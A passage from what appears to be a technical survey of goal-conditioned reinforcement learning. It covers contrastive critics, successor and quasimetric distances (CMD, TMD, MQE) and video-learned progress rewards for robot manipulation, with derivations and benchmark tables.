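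The image-based policies were fragile. In one pushing task, the camera moved with the robot's hand, so the edge of the table hid the puck at the start of an episode. Success fell from 75% with a fixed camera to about 35%. The 75% is higher than the figure for the same task in the main comparison. In another pushing task, a policy's success rate fell from 78% to 73% when the object changed from black to red, and to 0% when the table changed from white to yellow.

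### Temporal-difference versions

A Monte Carlo critic can use only futures that occurred after the recorded action. C-learning, which came two years before the general method, already had a way around this. The occupancy measure satisfies

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(the next state is g) + γ E[p(g | s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy takes there. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine turn this into three kinds of training example:

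- the next state, labelled as a true future, with weight 1 − γ;
- a random state g, labelled as random, with weight 1;
- the same random state g, labelled as a true future, with weight γw.

The weight w is the critic's current estimate of p(g | s′, a′)/p(g). Suppose w is 2 for some goal and γ = 0.9. The goal counts as a true future with weight 1.8 and as a random state with weight 1, so the critic for (s, a) moves towards a ratio of 1.8, which is γ times the next state's ratio. Because a′ comes from the current policy heading for g, the estimate no longer depends on what the recorded agent did next or where it was going, and it can improve along with the policy, even on old data.

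In a small continuous grid world with data from the policy under evaluation, Q-learning with relabelled goals had more than three times the error of C-learning. With data from another policy, C-learning's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's. Q-learning also depended heavily on the share of random goals in its training. According to the analysis of C-learning, the best share is (1 + γ)/2, or 99.5% at γ = 0.99, and experiments closely matched this. C-learning has no such setting to tune. On simulated robots it was competitive with the best Q-learning variants and clearly better at moving objects, although a mixture with the Monte Carlo loss worked better still on two of the object-moving tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues later found similarly that neither C-learning nor the Monte Carlo version was best on every task, while the sum of their losses was consistently among the best.

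Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, applied the same recursion to the multiple-choice loss. The weight becomes eᶠ at the next state divided by its average over the batch, which cancels the arbitrary offset. On a 5 × 5 grid, where they could compute the true occupancies, they measured how much data each method needed to match a given error:

| Method with 10 million transitions | Transitions the new method needed for a similar error | Ratio |
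|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo contrastive learning | 6,500 | about 1,500 |
| C-learning | 77,000 | about 130 |
| Successor representation, a classic method that stores a table of occupancies | 520,000 | about 20 |

The ratios are for prediction error on a tiny grid, and the gains in control were smaller. On the harder simulated Fetch arm tasks, the median improvement in success rate over the strongest competitor was twofold. The new method was also the only one with more than negligible success at lifting or sliding objects when working from images. It averaged 74.7% across the six AntMaze tasks, against 68.5% for QRL and 67.4% for Monte Carlo contrastive RL. It beat the Monte Carlo version by 5 to 14 points in the four smaller tasks but roughly matched it in the large maze.

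The recursion let the new method pass two tests on the grid that the Monte Carlo version failed. The first required combining parts of recorded trajectories into routes between starts and goals that no single trajectory connected. The second required finding a short path between two places when 95% of the recorded trips took a long path and only 5% took the short one. The Monte Carlo version's failures are consistent with contrastive RL's poor results on short recorded trips in Giammarino and Qureshi's experiments.

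When the Fetch environments corrupted each observation with probability 0.1, the new method kept its high success rates while QRL's fell significantly. However, the new method is more complicated and has more settings, and the hardest image tasks remained mostly unsolved.

### On a real robot

Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, kept the temporal-difference version of the binary loss and changed the way the networks are built and trained. They tested each change on a simulated arm that learned from recorded images and had to operate a drawer:

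- An image encoder with 3 layers succeeded 81% of the time and a standard 18-layer one 28%, probably because the larger network overfitted.
- Starting the last layer's weights within 10⁻¹² of zero gave 82%, compared with 33% for a range of 10⁻⁴. With such tiny weights, all the vectors begin almost in the same place, so the early training does not first have to pull together pairs that belong together.
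- Normalising the activations in each layer and randomly cropping the images were both critical.

They also used wider layers after the image encoder and batches of 2,048 examples. Together, these choices raised performance by 45% over the earlier contrastive implementation and made it roughly twice that of other goal-reaching methods. On one of five simulated tasks, in which a block hid the drawer handle, the method did worse than imitation and a goal-conditioned version of IQL.

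The same method also learned to control a real six-jointed arm from existing recordings of household manipulation, with each goal given as a single photograph. All the methods did similarly well at reaching for an eggplant. On the two harder tasks, moving a spoon and pushing a can, the contrastive agent succeeded in 60% of attempts, while imitation and IQL made no progress. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The contrastive agent's advantage on these two tasks is better supported than the 60% figure itself.

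One reason for the gap appears in the learned values. In a simulated task, the goal image showed the arm in a certain pose and a block in a certain place. The IQL critic gave a high value to an image with the arm in the right pose but the block in the wrong place, so its policy copied the pose and left the block alone. The stabilised contrastive critic gave that image a low value. Tian and colleagues had avoided the same shortcut by choosing harder counterexamples. Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that their loss automatically puts more emphasis on such counterexamples.

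### Networks with up to a thousand layers

Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers, and adding more usually helps temporal-difference methods little. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) suspected that contrastive reinforcement learning would benefit more from depth because it trains by classification, as large language models do. They used its online Monte Carlo version with InfoNCE and made both the critic and the policy deeper. Normalisation, a smooth activation function and shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block kept training stable.

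The table shows the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal, and the training time in hours.

| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Hours, 4 layers | Hours, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, push (easy) | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Arm, move between bins | 38 | 219 | 18.4 | 29.6 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 5.1 | 24.0 |
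| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 8.7 | 46.7 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12.5 | 50.3 |

The paper's largest reported gains, of up to 50 times and in the humanoid's big maze 1,051 times, come from tasks where the shallow network barely worked. On tasks it could already partly solve, the gains were between 1.8 and about 7 times. Deep contrastive RL beat all the other methods on eight of ten tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where soft actor-critic learned faster at first and the 64-layer agent did not overtake it. Doubling the depth to 8 layers helped more than making a 4-layer network up to eight times wider.

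Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked. With 256 layers, a humanoid in the U-shaped maze learned to fold forward and heave itself over the wall. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, where training took 134 hours instead of 3.

Depth also affected whether the critic accounted for walls. In one ant maze, the agent has to start by moving away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places near the start because they were close to the goal in a straight line, despite the wall in between. A visual distance makes the same mistake at A, but this critic made it even though it was trained on time. The 64-layer critic gave values that followed the corridor.

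Two further experiments tested why deeper networks did better. In the first, one agent collected all the data, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. With a shallow collector, both did badly, so depth helps the network represent the distances but cannot replace missing experience. The second experiment trained ants only on goals up to 3 units away and tested them on goals up to 6 units away, around the bend of a U. The 4-layer network solved only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest. Some stitching therefore came from generalisation, without temporal-difference learning.

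The gains from depth did not carry over to offline data. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two of three offline tasks and slightly improved it on the third. Part of the online gain came from the better data that a deep agent collects, and an agent trained on a fixed dataset collects no data. Deeper networks also did not help QRL.

### Vectors on a sphere

Even a deep contrastive critic is weak over long distances, because states far apart in time rarely appear together as a positive pair. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by dividing a long trip into short ones. Its method, C-Slerp, requires every vector to have length 1, so all states lie on a sphere. Eysenbach and colleagues found no consistent benefit from normalising the vectors in 2022, but C-Slerp uses the sphere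 to plan with a formula.

A second critic scores a pair of states as f(s, g) = ψ(s)ᵀRψ(g), where R is a learned rotation. Without R, f(s, g) would equal f(g, s). Applying the inverse of R to ψ(s) gives the typical direction of the representation one random delay later, and applying it again gives the direction after two delays.

A circle shows how this works. Suppose one delay turns a vector by 30 degrees, the start lies at 0 degrees and the goal at 90. Three turns lead from one to the other, so the plan has two waypoints, at 30 and 60 degrees. Going back means turning on through the remaining 270 degrees, which takes nine turns and eight waypoints. The trained vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the turns rarely land exactly on the goal. The method therefore

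1. scores each possible number of turns by how closely it brings the start to the goal, and draws a number with a preference for high scores;
2. spaces the waypoints evenly along the arc that covers the remaining mismatch;
3. sends the policy towards the farthest waypoint that the ordinary critic rates as reachable.

It repeats this at regular intervals, so the number of waypoints shrinks as the agent gets closer. No separate network chooses the waypoints.

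C-Slerp had the highest success rates on most of twelve simulated tasks. It learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or a sequence of easier goals. It also learned to stack five cubes with a gripper, which none of the compared methods ever did. On short tasks such as a two-cube tower, plain contrastive RL did about as well.

In the ablations, the gain depended on both the waypoints and the rotation. With a fixed number of waypoints, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. With the rotation R fixed to the identity, it did not learn the tested tasks. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to extend plain contrastive RL's horizon did not close the gap, which suggests that averaging over a longer future cannot replace splitting the path to the goal with waypoints.

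The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the score equals the log ratio of probabilities, up to a constant, and that the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. But the inner product of two unit vectors lies between −1 and 1, so for a given goal the most and least likely starting states can differ by at most a factor of e², about 7.4. Real differences are far larger, since some states cannot reach others at all. The formula is therefore an approximation, and its support is experimental. Park, Son and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with exact positions instead of images as input, and training took a very large amount of interaction, which would be hard to collect on a real robot.

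## Contrastive distances that account for chance

When outcomes are random, the number of steps from one state to another varies between attempts. The average over all attempts, including failed ones, could serve as the distance, but it is infinite if the agent has any chance of getting stuck forever. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that classical shortest-path planning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent reaches its target with probability 1. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, object that this assumption excludes ordinary problems, such as a plane that may crash if it flies into a storm. Park and colleagues go further and assume that nothing random happens, which they describe as common in goal-reaching work.

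If a route sometimes never reaches the goal, its average number of steps is infinite, however rare the failures are. A route that fails once in a million attempts therefore has the same average as one that fails 99 times in 100. A standard network also cannot output infinity, and *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) argues that this is why ordinary Q-learning with a reward of −1 per step fails to learn accurate distances. The average over successful trips, which Hartikainen and colleagues learn by regression, is finite but ignores the failures.

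Contrastive scores take failures into account, but flipping the sign of the score does not produce a usable distance. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain of three states, in which the agent always moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. Suppose γ is 0.9, the present moment counts as step 0, and the data contain equally many starts from each state. An agent starting in state 1 spends one step in state 2, so its occupancy there is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. State 2 makes up 0.063 of all future states in the data. The score is therefore log(0.09/0.063) = 0.35, which gives a negative distance, −0.35.

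| Trip | Minus the raw score | After subtracting the goal's distance to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.35 | 0.105 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.00 | 0.105 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.11 | 0.211 |
| 2 to 2 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 3 to 3 | −0.10 | 0 |

The raw distances break the triangle inequality because the direct distance from 1 to 3 is 0.11, while the two legs of the indirect route add up to −0.35. The last column gives the successor distance that Myers and colleagues propose, which satisfies the inequality.

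### The successor distance

The best contrastive critic is f(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g), possibly plus a constant. Subtracting this score from the goal's score with itself gives

f(g, a, g) − f(s, a, g) = log p(g | g) − log p(g | s, a).

The term log p(g), which made rarely visited places look close, cancels. In the earlier example, the raw score ranked the rarely visited cell C above B, although an agent at A was ten times less likely to end up at C than at B. Suppose an agent that starts at B has an occupancy of 0.6 at B, and one that starts at C has an occupancy of 0.2 at C. The distances from A are then log(0.6/0.30) = 0.69 to B and log(0.2/0.03) = 1.90 to C, so B is closer.

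Myers and colleagues define the successor distance between two states for the best available policy:

d(s, g) = min over policies π of log[p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s)].

The ratio has a simple meaning. Let T be the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, with T infinite if it never does. Before that moment the agent spends no time at g. Afterwards it is in the same position as an agent that started at g, only T steps later. Therefore p(g | s) = E[γᵀ] · p(g | g), and

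d(s, g) = −log max E[γᵀ].

A failed attempt contributes γ^∞ = 0 to the average, so failures raise the distance without making it infinite. The distance is infinite only when no policy has any chance of reaching the goal.

If every transition is certain and the shortest route takes n steps, the distance is n · log(1/γ). At γ = 0.9 each step adds 0.105, so the walk from A to B measures 0.84, the drop off the ledge 0.11 and the climb back 0.63. Myers and colleagues write that the distance equals the number of steps in this case, which is true up to the constant factor log(1/γ). Bohlinger and Peters express their regressed step counts in the same unit, so a distance of 1 is about 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

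The contrastive distance correctly ranks the unreliable jump that misled QRL as farther than the reliable 4-step ramp. Retrying the one-in-ten jump until it works has a score x that satisfies x = 0.9(0.1 + 0.9x), so x = 0.474, while the ramp scores 0.656. Taking negative natural logs gives distances of 0.75 for the jump and 0.42 for the ramp.

### Why the triangle inequality survives

The proof follows the one for expected step counts, with products in place of sums. Going from s to an intermediate state w and then to g is one way of reaching g, so the best policy for reaching g scores at least as high. If the two legs take T₁ and T₂ steps, their combined score is E[γ^(T₁+T₂)] = E[γ^T₁] · E[γ^T₂], because what happens after w depends only on w. Attempts that never reach w score zero. Taking −log turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

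Akella's process, in which the regressed distances were 1 for each short leg and 2.67 for the full trip, shows the difference. Half of the attempts go through a halfway state, and half of those reach the goal. The remaining attempts take a 3-step route that always reaches it. At γ = 0.9 each short leg has a successor distance of −log(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.80. The full trip has a distance of −log(0.25 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.729) = 0.57, well below the two legs' total of 1.60.

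Myers and colleagues prove the result for discrete states only. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) extends the idea to teams, with a separate successor distance over each agent's states.

### How much risk a shorter trip is worth

The logarithm puts time and probability on one scale. In another of Myers and colleagues' examples, an agent moves from state 1 to either state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and from there to state 4. The distance from 1 to 2 is log(1/γ) + log 2, where the first term accounts for the step and the second for the one-in-two chance. At γ = 0.9, halving the chance of success adds as much distance as 6.6 extra steps.

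That exchange rate can produce bad decisions. Suppose one action reaches the goal in 1 step 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever, while another route always arrives in 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky action scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the reliable route scores 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. An agent that minimises the successor distance therefore takes the risky action, which fails 60% of the time and saves nine steps when it succeeds.

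More data or a better network would not change this preference, because it is part of the definition. It also arises outside contrastive learning. With a reward of −1 per step until arrival and the same γ, the gamble has a value of −6.40 and the sure route −6.51. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a standard equivalence that explains the result. Discounting by γ has the same effect as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the attempt ends. Under that reading, the sure route gets the agent to its goal only 35% of the time and gambling is right, but a robot that can safely take ten steps does not face that danger.

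A larger γ reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99 the same gamble beats only sure routes longer than 92 steps, and at γ = 0.995 only those longer than 183. But some of the mazes described below take up to 4,000 steps. At γ = 0.995 a sure 4,000-step route scores about 2 × 10⁻⁹, the same as an immediate gamble with a two-in-a-billion chance of success.

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* describes two planning criteria that avoid this by maximising the probability of success first and minimising cost second. One counts only the costs of successful attempts. The other also counts the costs of failed attempts, up to the point where success becomes impossible. Both favour the sure 10-step route. They would also favour a 1,000-step detour to avoid a one-in-a-million failure, which most people would not want.

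### Learning the distance in one step or two

Myers and colleagues turned the definition into two training methods, both called contrastive metric distillation (CMD). Each gives the contrastive critic a quasimetric structure so that the network can join parts of different trajectories.

The one-step version builds the distance into the critic,

f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d((s, a), g),

where d is a metric residual network and c is an ordinary network whose only input is the goal. The loss asks the critic to pick the right future state for each state-action pair, and the right pair for each future state. The best critic then splits into the successor distance and a leftover term, log[p(g | g)/p(g)], which depends only on the goal and ends up in c. Without c, the critic could never output a positive score, because distances are not negative. After training, c is no longer needed.

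A quasimetric network compares two inputs of the same kind, so the goal must be paired with an action, as the current state is. Myers and colleagues use actions from other examples because the recorded action at the goal state could reveal where the agent was heading.

The two-step version first trains a standard contrastive critic and computes f(g, a, g) − f(s, a, g) from it. A separate quasimetric network then learns these differences as distances. Its loss pushes distances up wherever they fall below the differences. A Lagrange multiplier, as in QRL, keeps them from rising much above the differences for goals that the agent later reached. This version is useful when someone already has a trained contrastive network.

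In a two-dimensional navigation task, Myers and colleagues recorded four kinds of one-way trajectory and tested goals that often required combining them. Their method reached about 80% of random goals, and the best earlier method about 50%. On the AntMaze tasks the success rates, in percent, were:

| Maze and dataset | Contrastive RL | QRL | One-step CMD | Two-step CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 79.8 | 76.8 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
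| U-shaped, diverse | 77.6 | 80.1 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| Medium, play | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 71.5 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 71.8 |
| Large, play | 48.6 | 52.9 | 68.0 | 59.2 |
| Large, diverse | 54.1 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 63.6 |

The one-step version averaged 80.7%, against 74.7% for the temporal-difference contrastive method described earlier. Its lead over plain contrastive RL was largest in the large mazes, where stitching should matter most. Two-step CMD did no better than contrastive RL in the medium mazes. Myers and colleagues restricted the comparison to small networks and reported each method's best result during training, which inflates all the scores. They also did not vary how random the environment was. The experiments therefore support combining contrastive learning with the triangle inequality, but they provide little evidence on whether the new distance handles chance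 better.

### From the recorded distance to the optimal one

CMD learns a distance that reflects where the recorded agents tended to go. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* introduces temporal metric distillation (TMD), which adds two conditions that push this distance towards the optimal one. The network measures distances between two states, and between a state and a state-action pair.

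The first condition, action invariance, is d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every action, because choosing an action takes no time. Combined with the triangle inequality, it gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g).

A state is therefore never farther from the goal than its best action is. Ordinary Q-learning must explicitly search for the best action at this point, which is difficult when actions are continuous.

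The second condition, temporal consistency, is

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[e^(−d(s′, g))],

where the average runs over the possible next states s′, so an action that usually fails cannot pass for a reliable one.

The jump and the ramp show how the two conditions work together. Suppose the recorded agents jumped half the time and took the ramp the other half, choosing again after each failed jump. Their score at the foot of the ledge is 0.627, while taking the ramp scores 0.656 and jumping scores 0.598. Action invariance raises the score at the foot to 0.656, the better of the two. Temporal consistency then raises the score of jumping to 0.9(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.656) = 0.621, because an agent that fails once can still take the ramp. The ramp still scores higher, so applying the conditions again changes nothing.

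The paper proves that repeating these corrections on data from any policy that covers all states and actions leads to the optimal successor distance. In theory, training should start with the contrastive loss alone and gradually shift all the weight to the two conditions. In practice, the weights stay fixed, with the conditions weighted at 0.01 in medium-sized locomotion tasks and 0.1 elsewhere, so the trained distance is a compromise between the recorded distance and the optimal one.

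The OGBench results, in percent, include imitation and GCIVL, a temporal-difference method that learns optimistic values for states without a quasimetric.

| Agent, maze and data | TMD | CMD | Contrastive RL | QRL | Imitation | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium, short trips | 68.5 | 64.8 | 36.2 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 12.3 |
| Ant, large, short trips | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
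| Ant, large, long trips | 81.5 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 74.6 | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| Ant, teleporters, exploration | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 32.0 |
| Ant, teleporters, short trips, images | 38.5 | 36.0 | 31.7 | 1.4 | 31.8 | 1.4 |
| Point, teleporters, short trips | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 31.5 | 44.4 |

TMD helped most when the agent had to combine short trips, and made no difference with long ones. In the teleporter mazes, where outcomes are random, it beat the other contrastive and quasimetric methods in all three tests, by a wide margin with exploration data.

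The last row weakens the claim about chance. In that row, a method without any triangle inequality did much better than TMD, and plain imitation did slightly better. QRL's low figure is also in doubt, because Giammarino and Qureshi measured 42% for it on the same agent, maze and kind of data. Training details evidently matter as much as the choice of distance in this task.

In ablations on the same task, success fell from 29.3% to 18.5% without temporal consistency, to 13.3% without action invariance and to 9.8% without the contrastive loss. TMD's consistency loss is exp(d − d′) − d, where d′ is the target computed from the next state. This loss is smallest when e^(−d) equals the average of e^(−d′), and its gradient does not vanish when distances are large. Replacing it with a squared error or a cross-entropy loss roughly halved the success rate in a teleporter maze.

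### Looking many steps ahead

Temporal consistency links each state only to the next one, so information about a distant goal spreads slowly. The multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE) of Zheng and colleagues links a state to a waypoint k steps later in the same trajectory:

e^(−d((s, a), g)) ← E[γᵏ · e^(−d(w, g))].

In most examples, k comes from a geometric distribution with a mean of about 20 steps, cut off at the goal. In the other 10% to 20%, k is 1, which keeps neighbouring states consistent. MQE has no contrastive loss. It keeps action invariance but penalises violations with (e^(−d) − 1)², which cannot exceed 1. An unbounded penalty can drive all the latent vectors to zero, and TMD needs a carefully chosen weight to prevent this.

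The drawback of the longer links is that their k steps are whatever the recorded agent happened to do. If it wandered for 15 steps between A and the door, the target includes all 15. The triangle inequality can correct this only if another trajectory contains the 3-step route. This is why Zheng and colleagues prove only that the policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data, whereas the theorem for TMD guarantees the optimal distance.

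MQE has the weaker guarantee, but it did much better over long distances in their experiments. They built a "colossal" maze that is 50% longer and wider than the largest in OGBench and takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. When trained on recordings of long trips, a simulated ant using MQE reached its goal in 48.6% of attempts, against 22.5% for CMD and 22.3% for TMD. When the recordings covered only 4 metres each, it succeeded in 27.6% of attempts, and none of the seven other methods exceeded 0.5%.

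MQE reaches 26.5% for a humanoid in the giant maze with short trips, about four times TMD's 6.3% in the same paper, though the paper describes the gain as tenfold over the previous best methods. In tests by Yamada and colleagues, ReQRL and Eik-HiQRL did much better on the same task, but both use a separate critic for long-range navigation and assume deterministic dynamics. MQE is simpler because it uses one critic and one policy for everything.

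The choice of waypoints mattered a great deal in that humanoid task:

| How far ahead the waypoint lies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Geometric, sometimes the next state | 26.5% |
| Geometric only | 22.1% |
| Uniform, up to the goal | 18.9% |
| Uniform, 1 to 50 steps | 17.8% |
| Always 50 steps | 1.7% |
| Always the next state | 0% |

The three alternative ways of enforcing action invariance in MQE also performed worse, reaching between 7.9% and 11.3%. Across all 19 datasets, MQE averaged 36.3%, and the next best method, HIQL, which generates its own subgoals, averaged 18.7%. HIQL did better on most tasks in which an arm handles objects using camera images, such as a visual button puzzle where it reached 60.1% and MQE reached 17.9%.

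Zheng and colleagues also tested stitching on a real six-jointed robot arm. Each training recording shows a single skill, such as putting a banana on a plate. In the test, the arm had to perform several skills in sequence, given one photograph of the final result as the goal. The table shows each method's successes in 15 attempts. The methods include TRA, which imitates the data using contrastively trained goal vectors, and GCIQL, a goal-conditioned version of IQL.

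| Task | MQE | TRA | GCIQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Open a drawer and put an object in it | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On any single task, the gap between MQE and TRA could easily be due to chance. But over the four tasks that combine skills, MQE succeeded in 21 of 60 trials and TRA in 8, which is unlikely to be chance alone. MQE still failed at most of the longer sequences. The robot experiment did not include CMD, TMD or contrastive RL, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the multistep targets and how much from the quasimetric network.

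### When the quasimetric assumption may be wrong

Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual Advantage Fields* that MQE "can be sensitive to misspecification of the quasimetric prior" and typically needs stronger assumptions about the values than local temporal-difference methods do. They say this while reviewing earlier work and do not run an experiment to isolate the effect.

Exact optimal successor distances obey the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, so chance alone does not violate it. But the proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and during training the network has to fit data from agents that were pursuing many different goals. Wang and colleagues used a ring of three states to show that distances under such goal-dependent policies can violate the inequality.

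The scores in *Dual Advantage Fields* show that MQE's performance varies widely. In a puzzle where a robot arm presses nine buttons, each of which also switches its neighbours, MQE succeeded in 3% of attempts with noisy data, compared with 37% for contrastive RL and 95% for GCIQL. The noisy recordings may be the cause, because multistep targets include every detour in them. A wrong quasimetric assumption is not the obvious explanation, since the optimal distances in this puzzle also satisfy the triangle inequality. When Zemtsov and colleagues trained MQE to stack three cubes from noisy data, it reached 4%, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported 18.3% for the same task.

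*Dual Advantage Fields* also tests MQE in a teleporter maze, where outcomes are random. Zheng and colleagues report no results for such mazes. An ant trained with MQE on long recorded trips through the maze succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 46% for HIQL and 53% for OTA, another method with subgoals. MQE had no clear advantage over those two methods, even though both learn their values with a regression that is too optimistic when outcomes are random.

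*NFTR* (2026) responds to the same concern by relying less on an accurate distance. It argues that the performance of earlier quasimetric methods depends on how accurately the network recovers the true distance. *NFTR* uses the triangle inequality only to measure the detour through a candidate waypoint w, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g), and adjusts the weights of its training examples accordingly. On the way from A to B, the cell beside the door gives 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, while a cell one step in the wrong direction gives 1 + 9 − 8 = 2. The architecture guarantees that this difference is never negative, even before training. If all the distances were 30% too long, the two waypoints would still be ranked correctly.

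## Progress rewards learned from video

Most of the methods described so far train on recordings that include the agent's actions. Step counts require only the frames, so they can also come from videos of people doing housework. These videos contain no motor commands for a robot to copy, but a network can learn from them to estimate how far along a task an image is. A robot can then use that estimate as a reward while it learns its own commands.

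### A distance from videos of people

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) introduced Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP) in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They imagined a policy that controls the person in the video and receives a reward of −1 per frame until the last one. Learning that policy requires knowing the person's actions. However, if each action has a certain outcome, the problem has an equivalent form that contains only a value function and no actions.

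VIP sets this value to −d(o), where d(o) is the Euclidean distance between the encoded image o and the encoded goal image. It takes a stretch of video, treats the last frame as the goal, and trains the encoder to minimise

(1 − γ)·d(o₀) + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))],

where o₀ is the first frame and o and o′ are consecutive frames. The first term pulls the two ends of the video together. The second grows when the distance fails to fall from one frame to the next, and the exponential puts most of the weight on the steps with the least progress. The robot's reward is the drop in distance at each step, d(o) − d(o′).

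This is the loss in the released code. *TimeRewarder* points out that the equation printed in the 2022 paper has a different sign, and proves that the version in the code has no minimum. For a video of N steps, multiplying the correct discounted step counts by a constant c gives a loss of 1 − cγᴺ, which keeps falling as c grows. On the 8-step walk from A to B at γ = 0.9, the correct distances give a loss of 0.57, and doubling them gives 0.14. In practice, training often seems to settle on roughly a constant multiple of the correct distances, which preserves the ranking of steps, but this isn't guaranteed.

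Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained the encoder on Ego4D's first-person videos of everyday activities and did not adjust it for the robot. They tested it on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each seen from three cameras and specified by a goal image. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 40% of cases with the VIP reward but solved no task with a sparse success reward, even when the policy used VIP's encoding of the images. A planner that tried action sequences in the simulator succeeded in about 30% of cases with the VIP reward, and in 44% when it could try more sequences. With other pretrained encoders, trying more sequences often lowered the success rate, which suggests that the planner found images whose encodings were close to the goal's without getting closer to finishing the task.

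On a real arm, the reward was used to weight the actions in about 20 demonstrations per task, so that the policy learned most from those that made the most progress. Over four tasks with ten attempts each, the arm succeeded 34 times with these weights and 13 times when all actions were weighted equally. The gain was largest for folding a towel, where the arm succeeded nine times instead of two. With an encoder trained only on the robot's own demonstrations, the arm failed every time, so the human videos were essential.

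### Predicting the gap between two frames

VIP needs a picture of the goal, and its reward becomes less informative when the current image looks very different from it. *TimeRewarder* drops the goal picture. Its network takes frames u and v of a T-frame video and predicts the share of the video between them,

(v − u)/(T − 1),

which is negative when the frames are in reverse order. Training favours short gaps, since the reward depends only on adjacent frames.

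*TimeRewarder* tests its reward on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark, using 100 videos per task from a scripted controller. After 200,000 steps of practice, the agent succeeded almost every time on nine tasks. It also outperformed agents trained with Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks. Without the success bonus, the agent completed parts of the tasks but never a whole one in the same amount of practice.

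Videos of people helped when robot videos were scarce. On three tasks, success rates were low after training on either 20 human videos or one robot video, and substantially higher after training on both.

### Progress as a share of the whole task

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict progress on the whole task. The network receives the frames so far and a written instruction, and learns to output t/T at frame t of a T-frame video. If the instruction belongs to another video, the target is zero. The training data were five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of data from many robots.

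A policy pretrained on the 20 tasks then practised eight new ones, with only a sentence describing each. After 100,000 steps it succeeded 79% of the time, averaged over the middle half of the runs. Its success rate stayed near zero with only a success bonus and reached about 40% with the best competing reward model. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with the competing reward raised it from 8% to 10%.

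A person still had to reset the scene and signal success. The reward at each step is the predicted progress, not the increase in progress, and the episode ends on success. Without a large enough success bonus, a robot could therefore earn more reward by staying at 90% progress than by finishing.

Later models differ in what they predict. *Robometer* (2026) estimates progress, judges success and compares two attempts. Robo-Dopamine, according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), compares the images before and after a movement with the start and the goal, and estimates how far the robot moved between them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such reward models, including RynnValue, which predicts the seconds left until completion, and RoboReward, which grades the end of an attempt from 1 to 5.

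### Asking a language model to sort the frames

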